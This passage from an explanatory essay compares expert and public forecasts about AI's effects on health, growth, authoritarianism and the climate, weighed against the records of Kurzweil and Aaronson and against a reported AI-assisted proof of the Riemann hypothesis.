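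Much therefore depends on whether people keep control of the machines and how quickly the economy grows. Slow growth with cheap clean energy could be good for the climate and leave time to protect habitats. If the economy grew 20% a year, demand for land and materials could double in about four years, less time than many governments take to create a national park. Protecting land before machines make it more valuable would be much cheaper than buying it back afterwards.

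## Forecasts, expert surveys and past predictions

Nobody yet knows how fast a superintelligent economy would grow or who would control it, so researchers have asked people for forecasts. Experts expect AI to do far more for medicine than for democracy. But experts have often underestimated how fast AI would advance, and hardly any forecasts of its effect on poverty, tyranny or the climate are old enough to check.

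### AI researchers in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so the gap of about 70 years suggests that the dates are very rough.

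The researchers also estimated how likely technological progress worldwide was to speed up dramatically after machines could do every task. The median estimates were a 20% chance within two years and an 80% chance within thirty. So the typical researcher expected something like a Singularity eventually, but not a sudden one.

About 68% thought that such machines were more likely to be good than bad for humanity in the long run, though the median respondent also gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. This question was too broad to show much about what they expected for poverty or disease. For eleven more specific scenarios, 1,345 of the researchers rated how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. About 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% did the same for AI worsening economic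 inequality. People can worry a great deal about something they think unlikely, so these ratings can't be read as probabilities. All eleven scenarios were bad ones, so respondents could not answer that AI might reduce inequality.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports a survey conducted in 2022 and 2023. Of the officials surveyed, 38% expected AI to increase inequality in their communities, 10% expected it to reduce inequality and 32% expected no effect. Most (83%) expected more surveillance.

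### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel answers new questions about AI every month or so. One round, *Wave 2* (2025), had 277 experts, including 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The panel also includes superforecasters, who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, and members of the public. This mix suits questions about society better than a panel of only AI researchers would.

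In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what would happen if AI progress by 2030 was slow or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, which is fairly close to a Singularity. The table gives the median expert's answers from the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

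| Forecast | Recent figure | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years (2023) | 85 years | 95 years |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | None so far | 2% | 10% |

The rapid scenario is much better for health than the slow one, but it falls far short of Amodei's hope that nearly all natural infectious disease could be prevented or treated within 5 to 10 years. In that scenario, the median expert expects three such diseases to kill half a million people in 2050, twenty years after machines catch up with the best humans. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would make much difference soon, because weak health systems and poverty keep these deaths high. Others thought AI might prevent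 deaths by reducing poverty.

The difference between the two columns isn't purely the effect of AI, because a forecaster would reasonably consider that a world in which AI advances rapidly may also be more peaceful or have richer governments.

The panel expected rapid AI progress to raise growth less in developing countries than in rich ones. Rich economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades, and developing economies grew by 4.4% in 2025. At those rates, the output of developing countries doubles relative to that of rich ones in about 30 years. With rapid AI progress, the median expert expects growth in 2050 of 5% in rich economies and close to 6% in developing ones. At those rates, the same relative doubling would take about 73 years. Growth of 6% would still reduce poverty faster than growth of 4.4% if poor people got their share of it. But the developing group includes China,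 so its average is a poor guide to growth in the poorest countries.

The question about despotism covered only the ten largest economies. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. When the question didn't specify the pace of AI progress, the median expert expected roughly the same number in 2040. With rapid progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian. So these experts don't generally expect AI to end authoritarian rule in a large country by 2040, and they see a serious risk that it will make more of them authoritarian.

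Even careful questions can be hard to interpret. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that experts had predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, but an earlier report presented the result as the probability of rapid progress. If someone thinks there is a 30% chance that everybody will say so and a 70% chance that nobody will, the most likely share is zero, although the probability of rapid progress is 30%. The institute has since corrected the wording.

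### American experts and the public

In 2024 Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. It found the experts through the programmes of 21 conferences. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

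The experts' optimism depended heavily on the subject. According to Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years* (2025), 84% expected a positive effect on medical care and 69% on the economy, but only 11% on elections. An estimated 35% or so expected the environment to benefit. Pew reports that answer only by gender (43% of men and 18% of women), but its other results imply that about 70% of the experts were men. These results roughly match the order in which the theories and history suggest the four problems would benefit, though the questions were only about the United States, where very few people live on less than $3 a day.

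The public was more pessimistic than the experts about medicine and the economy, but the two groups were almost equally pessimistic about elections. The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026).

Survey results also depend on how researchers find respondents and word the answers. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 16% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on society. Two months later, 42% of the public group in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected a positive effect on the United States. Opinion probably hadn't changed that much. Many members of the institute's group had taken part in earlier research and were unusually engaged.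 Pew also let people answer "equally positive and negative", and 31% did.

### Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil has been making predictions with specific dates for longer than almost anyone. In 1990 he wrote that computers would beat the best human chess players by 2000, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. He also foresaw the enormous growth of the internet. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test by conversing so well that people took it for human. Many AI researchers thought that date was absurdly early, but it no longer looks early.

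Ray Kurzweil says that 86% of his 147 predictions were correct, according to AI for Good's *The future is better than you think*, but he graded them himself. When the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to judge Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009, they rated only about 42% as true or mostly true. For the 2019 predictions, the figure was about a quarter. Many of the failures were technical, such as his prediction that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to computers.

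His best-known political prediction, in a 1990 book, was that mobile phones and fax machines would weaken the Soviet state by ending its control of information. The Soviet Union broke up the following year, and Mikhail Gorbachev told him in 2005 that electronic communication had been a big factor in fostering democracy. But the Soviet Union already had a failing economy and republics demanding independence when the book appeared. The Chinese Communist Party has also stayed in power while governing more than a billion internet users, which suggests that new communications technology does not generally bring down such states.

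Kurzweil told an AI for Good summit that renewable energy was doubling every four years and that the world would run on it entirely in 2030. Renewables now generate about a third of the world's electricity, but electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. Counting fuel for transport, heating and industry, renewables supply around 15%. Even if that share doubled in the next four years, it would reach only 30% in 2030. Kurzweil was right that solar power would grow exponentially, but he badly underestimated how long it takes to replace equipment that burns fuel, such as blast furnaces and cargo ships, which can last for decades.

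He made a similar mistake about health. In 1999 he predicted that life expectancy would exceed 100 by 2019, but it was about 79 in the United States and 73 worldwide that year.

AI researcher Peter Norvig wrote in a comment on Aaronson's blog that some of Kurzweil's predictions strike him as wildly optimistic and based on little more than the idea that exponential curves continue. But he trusts Kurzweil's predictions more than his own, because Kurzweil has been right more often. That trust seems sensible for computing, but less so for energy and life expectancy.

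### Aaronson's mistake and the Riemann hypothesis

In 2008, Aaronson guessed that human-level AI was centuries or millennia away, but warned that surprises were possible. In a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky, he said that his uncertainty was "in the exponent", meaning that he didn't know whether to think in decades, centuries or thousands of years. In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), he admitted that he should have taken the possibility of a transformation within a decade more seriously.

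He also offers a partial defence. Yudkowsky had expected somebody to discover a key to AI, and Aaronson had doubted there was one. Both were surprised when progress came from making neural networks larger and training them on more data. Kurzweil foresaw the result, but Aaronson thought his dates were too precise to come from any sound method.

Aaronson decided that his real mistake was to demand evidence only from people who expected dramatic change. He thought he was completely uncertain, but in practice he assumed that things would stay much the same. People can make the same mistake about AI's effects if they say that nobody knows what superintelligence would do for the poor, then plan as if poverty will continue as before or as if it will disappear. Aaronson's mistake about timing doesn't affect his complaint that technology often fails to solve basic problems.

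In the discussion under *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson said that proving the Riemann hypothesis in a second or less would be a sign of greater-than-human intelligence. Understanding AI reported that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach, though he said Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

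The work took far longer than a second, so AI has not met Aaronson's standard as he stated it, though mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859. In August, three months before the proof, Aaronson had already written in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that this was "pretty clearly the last year" of mathematical research in its familiar style. The proof is excellent evidence that AI can do some of the hardest intellectual work, but very weak evidence about poverty or despotism, because nobody with power or money had a reason to stop Alpöge, and proving the hypothesis didn't require delivering anything to poor villages.

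The proof also came much sooner than the experts expected. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In 2023 the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues thought AI would need 27 years to have an even chance of being able to solve a problem of that kind. It took three, though with Alpöge's help. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The early success suggests that the experts were too cautious, though a single case doesn't refute that forecast.

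### Technical progress and social effects

The most direct comparison of forecasts with outcomes comes from a survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their careers and unusually worried about AI, forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that they predicted scores on standard AI tests well. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best AI result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on cybersecurity tasks, where they expected 62% and AI reached 82%.

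The forecasters were less accurate about the two effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

This comparison is a little unfair to the social forecasts. A test score can't go above 100%, so a forecast of 62% can't be half the true figure, as the revenue forecast nearly was. The revenue question also gave people an out-of-date starting figure. The technical forecasts look good here partly because they covered only a year. By contrast, in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

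Older evidence suggests that social forecasting is difficult. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts, and reported in 2005 that simple statistical rules were more accurate. But he didn't ask the same experts to predict technology, so his study can't show whether social or technological change is harder to forecast.

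*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. Two economists could agree that superintelligence will exist in 2035 and still disagree about whether wages will rise.

Forecasters may well be worse at predicting social effects than technical progress, because social effects depend on laws, prices and other people's decisions as well as on the technology. But the evidence is thin, consisting mainly of two questions about a single year and the record of one famous optimist who also got many technical predictions wrong. Neither question was about poverty, disease, despotism or the environment. The panel's forecasts on authoritarian rule can be checked in 2040, and those on tuberculosis,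 HIV and malaria in 2050.
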